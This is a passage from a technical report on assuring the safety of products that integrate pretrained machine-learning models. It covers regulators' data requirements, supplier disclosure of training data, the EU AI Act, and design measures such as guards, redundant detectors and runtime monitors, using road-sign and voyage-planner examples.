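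Under another objective, DM-08, applicants should confirm that the data used for training, validation and verification were appropriate. EASA does not mention DM-08 in its discussion of off-the-shelf models, but describes it as "systematically applicable" in a note on changes to previously developed models. If an assessor also applied it to off-the-shelf models, the integrator would again have to justify the training data.

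For fine-tuned models, EASA points out that a network's early layers can learn simple features, such as edges and colours, that may not be specific to one dataset or task. This gives some support to the claim that the fine-tuning data determine the behaviour that matters. But the experiments on bias transfer showed that biases from pretraining can survive fine-tuning on clean data, so the early layers are not always harmless.

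EASA is more specific than AMLAS about how much of the operating environment to test. Its anticipated way of confirming that verification is complete includes evaluating the model over all *pairs* of parameters in the operational design domain. The road-sign grid has three conditions with four levels and three with three levels, so the number of pairs of levels is

$$3(4 \times 4) + 9(4 \times 3) + 3(3 \times 3) = 183$$

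compared with 1,728 full combinations. One photograph shows 15 pairs at once. To get 59 photographs of every pair, the team would need at least 16 × 59 = 944 photographs of stop signs, a tiny fraction of the 101,952 tests for the full grid. This is a practical target for an integrator, but it would not show how the detector copes with three conditions at once, such as a half-hidden sign in fog after dark.

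### Rules still in preparation

EASA intends applicants to use the concept paper as guidance until formal rules are available. On 10 November 2025 the agency published its first proposal for such rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness written in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first element of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

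In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. This is essentially why integrators have a problem when they cannot see the training data. Rules that let an applicant ignore the pretraining data completely would be hard to reconcile with EASA's statement, so the supplier's documentation will probably remain important.

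The aviation industry is writing its own standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only supervised learning that stops before the model goes into use, and excludes the two most critical development assurance levels, A and B. A vision model pretrained on labelled images might fit these limits, but a language model pretrained on unlabelled text seems to fall outside them.

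The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the two organisations were aiming at the time to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples should follow by the end of June 2027.

### Where the data argument goes

Only a proven-in-use argument replaces the argument from training data. Enough hours of operation in the same conditions would be direct evidence about the model, whatever its training data were. Few integrators of pretrained models could use this argument, because they usually want a recent model for a new product, and the first release has no operating history.

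The other rules mostly change who must argue that the training data were suitable. For a safety element out of context, the supplier must make the argument for an assumed product. EASA bases part of the argument on the supplier's documentation and part on the applicant's tests. The SOUP rules do not require anyone to make it, so complying with them gives an assessor no reason to think that the pretraining data were suitable.

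Moving the safety argument to the supplier can be reasonable, because the supplier has the data and could check them with far less effort than each of its customers could. But someone still has to connect those checks to the hazards of a particular product. For the stop-sign detector, the supplier can do most of this by assuming that the detector will be used in a car. For a general-purpose model, the supplier can describe its data and the integrator its hazards, but none of these rules provides a method for relating the two.

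## What suppliers disclose about training data

The supplier is usually the only organisation that can check the pretraining data, so an integrator's first step is to ask the supplier about it. A full answer would cover the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance (the four AMLAS properties) for the conditions in which the product will operate. Suppliers could in principle provide much of this information, but most currently disclose very little.

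### Datasheets, model cards and bills of materials

A *datasheet* is a set of written answers to standard questions about a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The dataset's creators explain how they collected and labelled the data, what errors they know of and, if the dataset is a sample of a larger set, how representative it is. In the road-sign example, a datasheet for the truck's images could name the cameras and the countries, which would support a claim of relevance. It could support a claim of completeness only if someone had recorded the weather in each image.

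A *model card* describes the trained model, often with only a short section on training data. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data in full, but wanted at least its distribution over the relevant factors, which for a road-sign model would be something like the weather table. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, add that model cards typically do not separate claims from evidence, and that suppliers tend to promote their product instead of setting out its limitations. An integrator that used a sentence from a model card as evidence in its safety case would often be supporting one claim with another.

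A *bill of materials* for AI is a machine-readable list of what went into a system. SPDX 3.0, a standard format from 2024, has fields for a dataset's size, its known biases and the sensor that recorded it, which would help in comparing cameras. Most of these fields are optional, so a valid file can be nearly empty. The format is better for identifying data than for describing them. A supplier can include a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the dataset, so that the integrator can tell whether two versions of a model were trained on the same data.

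In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes using hashes to attach safety claims to datasets and models, so that software can check the claims automatically. Zhao points out that a claim about data may need to change when it is applied to a model. For example, "this dataset contains no personal information" is either true or false, but the corresponding claim about the trained model is a measured probability that it resists leaking what it memorised. Similarly, showing that a dataset contains foggy images does not establish that the model works in fog.

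### Contracts between supplier and integrator

Carmakers already divide safety work with their suppliers by contract, in what ISO 26262 calls a *development interface agreement*. It sets out which company carries out each safety activity and which work products they exchange. For a model, the agreement could require the supplier to collect and check data against the integrator's requirements, such as DR1 to DR5.

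A contract like this could cover all four properties, but only if the parties sign it before training. For an existing model, the supplier can promise to answer questions, give notice of new versions and allow an audit, but it cannot promise to have collected different data. It might also offer to pay for any accidents, which would protect the integrator financially but give an assessor no reason to think the data were suitable.

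What a supplier discloses also depends on the integrator's bargaining power. A carmaker can dictate terms to a small company that builds sign detectors, but a medical-device start-up that uses a large language model will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### The Turing framework for national security

Powell and Oswald designed their framework for the UK's national security bodies. They note that suppliers often have significant bargaining power in contract negotiations, even with these bodies. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. One government interviewee called data provenance the "biggest issue" with third-party AI.

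The framework has four parts: a template called a *system card*, guidance on what counts as good evidence, training for the people who review it, and contract clauses that oblige suppliers to share information. Ideally, the supplier and the customer complete the system card together, and it then serves as the assurance case. The people who assess the card should not be the people who completed it.

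The card's supply chain section is the most relevant to training data. For each stage of development, it lists the organisation responsible and a contact person. It then records the training data the supplier used and the source of the data, with links to the full datasets if possible and to any audits. The customer can add reports from visits to the supplier's premises. If the supplier will not provide the information and no contract compels it to, the customer fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

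The framework organises the evidence sensibly and makes missing information visible. But its questions about data mainly concern provenance, which helps in judging whether the data is relevant and whether someone may have tampered with it. A supplier could answer them all without revealing whether the data included signs in fog. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a summary on the UK government's website, lists suppliers' reluctance to share information as a limitation. Powell and Oswald illustrated the framework with hypothetical cases and recommended trials on real ones, so their report does not show how suppliers would respond.

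### Inspection by a trusted third party

A supplier that will not show its training data to customers might show it to an auditor. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for confidential material, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an auditor opens. A *secure enclave* could go further by letting an auditor run agreed calculations on the data but not copy it. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

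Inspection could support all four properties. The auditor could draw the random sample of 300 labels that the integrator needs to check accuracy, and search for stop signs in heavy rain to check completeness. However, the auditor has to know what to look for. A general certificate of data quality would be of little use to the road-sign team because it would not cover the team's list of conditions. Each integrator would need its own inspection, or one shared with companies that make similar products.

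### Proofs of what a model was trained on

An integrator might also doubt that the data an auditor saw were the data that trained the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose a way to check this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The supplier gives a verifier its data, training code and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier reruns short stretches of training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. The verifier has to handle the data, so this method works best alongside an inspection.

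A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid revealing the data. The supplier publishes a code that commits it to a dataset, then proves mathematically that training on that dataset produced the model. The cost is the main obstacle. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a network with ten million weights. At that rate, one pass through the road-sign team's 52,000 images would take

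$$\frac{52{,}000}{16} \times 15\ \text{minutes} \approx 34\ \text{days}$$

and one pass through 300 million images would take more than 500 years. Faster methods may come, but the proof establishes only which data the supplier used. It could confirm a count of images labelled "fog", but not that the labels are right.

Statistical tests on the finished model, such as those for contaminated test sets, take less work. They can sometimes show that a model was trained on a particular file, but this helps little with any of the four properties.

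| Evidence | Relevance | Completeness | Accuracy | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Good | Only for conditions the supplier recorded | Describes the labelling and known errors | Good, if it includes counts |
| Model card | Some | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Bill of materials | Some | Little | Little | Little |
| Contract signed before training | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Third-party inspection | Good | Good, if the auditor has the integrator's list of conditions | Good, from a random sample | Good |
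| Cryptographic proof | Confirms which dataset | Only for labelled conditions | None | Confirms counts of labels |

### What suppliers publish in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each for its flagship model at the time. Twelve indicators concern how the company acquired its data. Another five cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether an outsider has direct access to the data, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone to replicate them.

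| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Companies scored lower on average for data properties than for any other area of the index. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned only one point in this area, for disclosing how much data they used. At most two of the 13 companies, IBM and possibly Writer, therefore gave an outsider direct access to the data. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, which an integrator would need to know before relying on the supplier's test results.

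Disclosure also seems to be getting worse. The average score over all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though part of the fall may be because Wan and colleagues made some indicators stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

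Even full marks would leave a large gap in a safety case, because the five indicators on data properties do not cover label errors or a product's operating conditions. An integrator using IBM's model would know far more than one using OpenAI's, but it would still have to ask IBM about gale warnings in the training data.

### One disclosure against the road-sign requirements

The index covers mostly language models, while the road-sign team needs a vision model. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data for one of Meta's vision models unusually well. The model learned from 142 million images without labels. Some came directly from public datasets, and the researchers found most of the others by searching 1.2 billion web images for pictures that resembled those in existing datasets. The paper lists these datasets and how many images each contributed, but Meta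 did not release the full collection.

| Data requirement | What the team can learn from the paper |
|---|---|
| DR1: images like those from the car's camera | About 1.4 million images come from Mapillary, a collection of street photographs from many different cameras |
| DR2: only signs found on UK roads | Not met, because the Mapillary images come from cities around the world, London among them |
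| DR3: boxes contain the whole sign | Does not apply, because training used no boxes |
| DR4: equal numbers of each sign | Nothing, because the counts are by source and not by sign |
| DR5: every viable combination of conditions | No record of weather, glare or damage |

Judged by the disclosure alone, the model meets none of the applicable requirements. But the disclosure is still useful because the team can obtain and inspect the public datasets it names. Meta included three of these datasets unchanged, and they make up about 12% of the collection. The team could run most of its five checks on the Mapillary photographs and learn what images of British streets the model was trained on.

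The list also shows that up to a million of the web images were included because they resemble Cityscapes, a set of driving scenes whose creators deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. The web images probably show mostly fair weather too, so the team has a specific reason to test its detector in heavy rain. Under AMLAS, a team that reuses data is expected to make this kind of observation, and here it can do so without seeing the web images. But it cannot count how many of them show rain, so it has some evidence for relevance and almost none for completeness.

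### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act gives both integrators and suppliers duties on training data. An integrator that sells a high-risk system under its own name is normally the *provider* of that system. The supplier of a large general-purpose model has separate duties. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for enforcement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists the current dates.

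| Provision | Who has the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, data governance | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I |
| Article 25, cooperation | Provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers | The same dates |
| Article 53, information about models | Supplier of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025 |

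Under Article 10, the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible, in view of the system's purpose. These requirements are close to the four AMLAS properties. The provider must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. Article 10 has no explicit exception for pretraining data and no guidance on how a provider could assess data it has never seen. The Act's recitals allow providers to use outside firms that certify data governance, but the supplier would still have to give those firms access to its data.

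Article 10 does not apply directly to the road-sign detector. Cars and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I, and under the European Union's regulation such products are, for most purposes, not directly subject to the Act. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B too, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The laws for each sector will eventually include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 10 but not Article 25. A carmaker could therefore acquire duties on data without its suppliers acquiring a matching duty to help. Medical devices are in Section A, so the full rules can apply to the maker of a model that reads mammograms.

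Article 25 may be the most useful provision for an integrator. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The supplier can still protect its trade secrets. Suppliers that publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Even for a general-purpose model, it is hard to see how a written agreement would work if the integrator simply downloaded the weights.

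Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that Article 53 already applies and that the amendments did not postpone it. The article also covers suppliers based outside the EU, according to the text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Suppliers must give integrators the information listed in Annex XII, which for data covers type, provenance and curation methods. Regulators can request more under Annex XI, including the number of data points, their main characteristics and the supplier's methods for detecting unsuitable sources and biases. These details would be more useful to integrators than the information they receive, but they have no right to them. Free and open-source models are exempt from the duty to inform integrators unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

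Every supplier of a general-purpose model also has to publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's template calls for the main datasets and the web domains that contributed the most content. This helps authors find out whether a supplier used their work. An integrator could learn that a supplier had copied images from a particular photography site, but not what the images showed.

Many vision models fall outside Article 53 because they do not count as general-purpose. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ calculations. A model like DINOv2, which only converts images into features for other software, would not normally meet this definition. If its licence is open, the exemption in Article 25 would probably apply too.

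None of these provisions would let an integrator judge the coverage of the training data. A supplier could probably satisfy the data part of Annex XII with a few paragraphs stating that it used public web images and licensed photographs and removed duplicates and unsafe content. Article 10 requires completeness, but it puts the duty on the integrator. Technical standards may eventually clarify how much evidence is enough, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Commission requested for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management.

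### Why suppliers keep their data secret

Suppliers have good reason to be careful about what they disclose, because choosing and filtering data takes a great deal of work and a competitor could copy the result. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it spent $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, including $4 million on data processing, twice the cost of the final pretraining run.

Copyright is probably a stronger deterrent to disclosure. Wan and colleagues suggest that current lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing training data, and mention Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. A supplier that published a list of the books it trained on would give potential claimants evidence. Showing the list to an auditor in confidence might not remove the risk, because a court could order the auditor to produce its records.

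Training data can also include private information or illegal material. LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of web images, included links to suspected images of child abuse. Its publisher withdrew the list in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford found these links, and released a cleaned version in 2024. The researchers could find the links only because the list was public, but a cautious company might conclude from this case that it should never publish such a list.

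These reasons justify withholding the data, but they are weaker reasons to withhold summary statistics. A supplier could reveal that it had 40,000 images of stop signs, 900 of them in fog, without exposing any author's work or giving much away to competitors. Suppliers that don't publish such figures may not have counted. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation in disclosure between companies to choice, because IBM disclosed everything they asked about its data while working under the same laws as its American competitors.

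### Models with public training data

An integrator can avoid negotiating with a supplier by choosing a model whose training data are public. Few of the best-known open models meet this condition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Models with public training data come mainly from non-profits and public bodies, such as Ai2 and a Swiss public consortium that released its national model with the data and training code.

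With public data, the integrator can support claims that the data contain something. Suppose a search for stop signs in fog returns 40,000 images, and a reviewer checks 300 of them at random and finds that 240 are correct. The share of correct results is then at least 76% with 95% confidence:

$$0.80 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{300}} \approx 0.76$$

So the data contain at least 30,000 such images, even if the search missed some. The integrator could repeat the search for each combination in DR5, which requires only that samples exist. It could also search for its own verification images and remove from the verification set any that were in the training data.

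Balance is harder to establish, because the integrator would need to know how many images each search missed. If a search finds nothing, the data may contain no such images or the search may have missed them. The integrator can measure how often a search misses images by adding a few hundred known examples to the data and counting how many it finds.

If the integrator finds a serious gap, it can add suitable images during fine-tuning. Removing bad data is more expensive, because someone has to retrain the model. IBM spent $2 million on the final pretraining run for a model that is small by current standards, with eight billion weights.

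How much capability an integrator loses by choosing a model with public training data depends on the task, and for image models there can be no loss. In *DataComp* (2023), Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues used 1.4 billion public images and captions to train a model with the same design and amount of computing as one of OpenAI's CLIP models. It classified 79.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly without fine-tuning, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's version, whose training data are private. The DataComp dataset is a list of links, some of which no longer work, so an integrator could search most of the images but not all. For a narrow task like detecting road signs, this would be a reasonable trade-off for being able to inspect the training data.

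For language models, the loss is likely to be greater. Mozilla reports that models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models by about four months on average, but that figure is for the strongest open-weight models, which generally come without their training data. The voyage planner's developers might find that a fully open model reads gale warnings well enough, since the task is narrow and they can test it. A company that needs a model to plan a whole voyage from conflicting reports would have more reason to choose a stronger model with undisclosed training data.

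## Designing the system to rely less on the model

An integrator can also accept that it will never be able to defend the pretraining data, and design the product to depend less on the model. If other parts of a car catch most of the stop signs that the detector misses, a weaker detector may be good enough. The integrator then needs less confidence in the detector, and so less evidence about its data.

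### Allocating safety requirements

In Stage 1 of AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues instruct the team to consider the rest of the system when allocating safety requirements to the model. Redundancy from components that are not machine-learned "may reduce the assurance burden on the ML component", and the team should relax the model's requirements accordingly.

Suppose a car may miss at most one stop sign in 10,000. If the car relies on its camera alone, the detector has to achieve this by itself, and the team needs about 30,000 tests without a miss to show it with 95% confidence. Now suppose the car also looks up stop signs on a stored map that lacks 1% of them. The car misses a sign only if both sources fail:

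$$P(\text{car misses}) = P(\text{map lacks the sign}) \times P(\text{detector misses} \mid \text{map lacks the sign})$$

The detector may now miss up to 1% of the unmapped signs, which takes only 299 tests to show.

Those tests have to use unmapped signs. Many will be temporary signs at roadworks, perhaps on a stand and half hidden by cones, so the detector may do worse on them than on ordinary signs. If it missed 10% of them, the car would miss one sign in 1,000. But the team can find such signs fairly easily by asking road authorities what has changed since the map was made. An advantage of conventional redundancy is that engineers can often work out in advance where a map or a simple program will fail, whereas they discover a learned model's failures mainly by testing.

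The team needs evidence for the map too. The AMLAS argument for the model is based on the assumption that the team allocated the requirements correctly, and the evidence for this belongs in the safety case for the whole car. The team should also ask how the map company found the signs. If the company used a detector built on the same pretrained model, the map may lack the same signs that the car's detector misses.

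### Conventional checkers

A *guard* is a separate component that checks a model's output while the system is running and blocks anything unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend one for tasks whose answers are difficult to produce but simpler to check. They compare this to a nuclear reactor, where a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow are enough to keep the core within safe limits without a detailed model of what is happening inside it.

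The ship's voyage planner suits this design. A conventional program can compare each proposed route with the charts and the ship's draught, and reject any route that crosses a sandbank. The integrator can assure that program like other software. For this hazard, the language model's training data hardly matter, because a bad model would only cause more rejected routes. Gales are harder to check for, because if the program relies on the language model's reading of the weather warnings, it will approve a route through a gale that the model missed. The program needs a separate source of weather data, such as a numerical forecast.

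*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar guard for a drone. The guard limits the commands from a learned flight stabiliser so that the propellers never receive an unexpectedly large change of direction. The paper adds that such a guard may make the assurance requirements on the model less demanding.

In their sepsis example, a model recommended a sudden large change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure in 756 of 2,160 cases (35%). Clinicians had made such a change in 3% of the same cases. The developers changed the training and reduced the model's rate to 8%. An integrator that could not retrain the model could instead send every large change it recommended to a doctor. That would catch all 756 but miss any small change that was wrong for the patient.

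For the road-sign detector, a checker can reject a phantom sign that appears in only one frame or seems to float above the road. It can do much less about a missed sign, because there is no output to check. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for missed pedestrians. Since people do not suddenly disappear, the car can assume that someone it has detected is still there when the model misses them for a few frames. This does not help if the model never detects the pedestrian.

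*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts a geofence with a collision guard for a self-driving car. A geofence keeps the car inside a permitted area and needs only the car's position, so engineers can assure it by conventional methods. A collision guard has to perceive other road users, so it will probably need machine learning as well.

### A second channel

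If the checker has to be another learned model, the integrator has two channels doing the same job. Suppose the car has two stop-sign detectors, each of which misses 1% of signs, and the car stops if either of them reports one. If their failures are independent, the car misses

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or one sign in 10,000. The price is that false alarms nearly double.

Now suppose both detectors perform poorly in fog, perhaps because neither supplier had many foggy images, and that 2% of approaches to a sign are foggy.

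| Conditions | Share of approaches | Each detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2% | 40% | 16% |
| No fog | 98% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| Overall | 100% | About 1% | 0.32% |

Each detector still misses about 1% of signs overall, and within each kind of weather their failures are still independent. Yet the car now misses about one sign in 310, 32 times as many as before. This can happen even if the detectors share no code, as long as they perform worse in the same conditions.

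For two channels that each fail with probability *p*, the general formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \varphi\, p(1-p)$$

where φ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. In the fog example φ is 0.31. At *p* = 1%, a correlation of just 0.01 doubles the rate at which both fail.

Correlation between failures matters more as the channels become more reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million demands, but a correlation of 0.31 would make that about once in 32,000. They argue that nobody can validate this independence. Confirming the one-in-100-million rate by testing the pair directly would take about 300 million demands without a failure. In their paper on where AI assurance might go wrong,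 they conclude that a second, diverse channel probably makes a system significantly safer, but adds much less to confidence that it is safe.

A strong correlation is much easier to detect. In 10,000 approaches, the team would expect both detectors to miss the same sign about once if their misses were independent, and about 32 times in the fog example.

### How often models fail together

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran several object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. For each combination of detectors, they calculated the share of detections, including missed objects and false alarms, that all of them got wrong.

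| Detectors | Wrong for all of them |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, from the same family | 14.5% |
| YOLOv8n on five cameras | 9.7% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS, a different design | 7.8% |
| Five different designs | 4.4% |

If the failures had been independent, either pair would have been wrong together less than 4% of the time. The different design helped more than feeding four more cameras to the same model, but the failures were still far from independent. These figures are a best case, because they assume that the car always picks the correct detector when two disagree. The experiment compared detector designs, so it cannot show how much of the correlation came from training data.

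Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. An integrator that picks the two best models available may therefore get two that often make the same mistakes.

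Kim and colleagues compared two Meta models, a language model and a related one that also handles images. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. The researchers think this fits with Meta having built the second model on the first. Two products built on one pretrained model might make equally similar errors. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer who judged by company name would have thought these two models were diverse.

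Using more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not show which one. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), averaging 30 estimates from the same model typically reduced the error by 1% to 2%, whereas unbiased, independent estimates would have reduced it by at least 57%.

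Shared training data are a likely cause, but these experiments do not prove it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar fine-tuning as possible explanations. Some of the correlation would occur anyway, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

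Difficult tasks can also lead separate developers to the same mistake. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same missile-defence program, this time with 48 versions written by AI agents. Two or more versions failed together in 429 of a million tests; if their failures had been independent, 115 would have been expected. Many versions made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle around them.

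Voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very bad version accounted for more than half of the original average, and the other two could outvote it, so the improvement is less impressive than it sounds. But it shows that redundancy can be worth having even when components do not fail independently, particularly as protection against one bad component.

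An integrator that adds a second closed model cannot check whether the two models learned from the same data, because it cannot inspect either model's pretraining data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, since vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes start from the same base models.

A different kind of sensor is a better source of diversity. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), low sun can blind a camera while a radar still measures distances correctly, but this independence can break down, for example if a software fault delays the data from the sensors before the car combines them. A radar also cannot read a stop sign, so it is more useful for detecting obstacles.

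### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking during operation that inputs are close to the training data. One common method takes the values *z* that an image produces inside the network and measures how far they are from those of a reference set:

$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the average of the reference values and Σ describes how they vary. If *d* is above a chosen threshold, the car slows down or alerts the driver.

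The reference set ought to include the pretraining data, but the integrator has only its own fine-tuning and test images. The monitor might therefore raise an alarm in snow because the integrator has no pictures of snow, even though the detector works well there thanks to the supplier's images. That mistake is inconvenient but fairly safe. It is more dangerous when an ordinary-looking image triggers a fault left over from pretraining and the monitor raises no alarm because the image resembles the integrator's own.

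There is still a good case for using the integrator's test images as the reference. They represent the conditions in which the integrator has evidence that the detector works. An alarm therefore means that the car has met conditions the integrator has not tested, which is a sound reason to slow down whatever the supplier's data contained. The monitor helps to keep the car within its tested conditions, but it does not show that the detector is safe in them.

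The values *z* also come from the supplier's network. If the network did not learn to distinguish wet snow from rain in pretraining, a monitor based on its internal values may not distinguish them either. To predict when a detector has missed a person, *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) compares the detector's internal features with those of a foundation model trained on a very large set of images. This could catch silent failures that an output checker cannot, but the monitor then depends on the foundation model's pretraining data, which the integrator has not seen.

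Simple sensors avoid this problem. In one AMLAS example, a car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark for its pedestrian detector. The integrator can design this without the training data, as long as it knows that darkness affects the detector. Under AMLAS, the team logs the errors it expects from the model, then argues that the system will detect each one and respond safely. An integrator can log the errors it finds in tests, but without the pretraining data it will have fewer clues about which others to expect.

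### Human review

A person can also act as the second channel, and has the advantage of not having learned from the supplier's dataset. Hawkins and colleagues let the team count human oversight when allocating requirements, but want the team to consider *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

People are more likely to miss a model's errors when the errors are rare. If a voyage planner produces one plan a day and one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, the ship's officer will see a dangerous plan about once every three years. After hundreds of good plans, few people would check the next one as carefully as the first. The integrator can measure how well officers check plans by putting deliberately bad ones into training exercises and counting how many the officers catch.

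A radiologist who records a finding before seeing the model's answer gives a more independent opinion than one who is asked to confirm it. Habli and colleagues point out that workplace culture can also undermine oversight if staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI. Some tasks leave people too little time to step in. A driver who has been looking away may have less than six seconds before the car reaches a stop sign.

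### The model within a whole-system safety case

York's BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") shows where these measures would go in a safety case. Its top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The next level is a safety argument for the whole system, which covers redundancy, monitoring and human control. The safety argument depends on the same two kinds of model argument that McDermid and colleagues sketch. One is for purpose-specific models and follows AMLAS, and the other is for general-purpose models.

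Because developers often build purpose-specific models on general-purpose ones, Habli and colleagues include an optional link between the two model arguments. An integrator could use this link to bring in the supplier's evidence, but most of that evidence would not address the training data. The general-purpose argument is meant to show that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, such as helping someone to make a weapon. It does not cover whether the training images included signs in fog. The AMLAS part still contains the claim that the data requirements are sufficient. Good system design can therefore lower the performance that the model needs, but the integrator still lacks the data argument.

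Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, would put much less weight on the model argument. They want engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They would treat a learned model as an untrusted black box, because engineers do not know exactly how it works, and have something outside it check its behaviour. They are sceptical of fine-tuning as a safety measure, and elsewhere compare it to a fox guarding a henhouse.

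This position suits an integrator because it does not depend on access to the pretraining data. Bloomfield and Rushby would not trust the model even if the supplier published everything. They also acknowledge that developers who use a pretrained model cannot make it more dependable by choosing its training data carefully.

The guard is the weak point of this approach because, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept, a guard for perception may itself need AI. They call for research on AI checkers that differ from the model and fail less often, with evidence for both properties. An integrator would have to get that evidence from tests, and would again want to know what data the checker learned from. The measured correlations also suggest that diversity will be difficult to establish. Their approach is therefore most convincing when the guard is conventional.

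### Tasks that nothing simpler can check

How much an integrator gains from these designs depends on whether anything simpler than the model can judge its output.

| Task | What can check the output | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a ship's route | A program with charts and a numerical forecast | Mainly whether the route is efficient |
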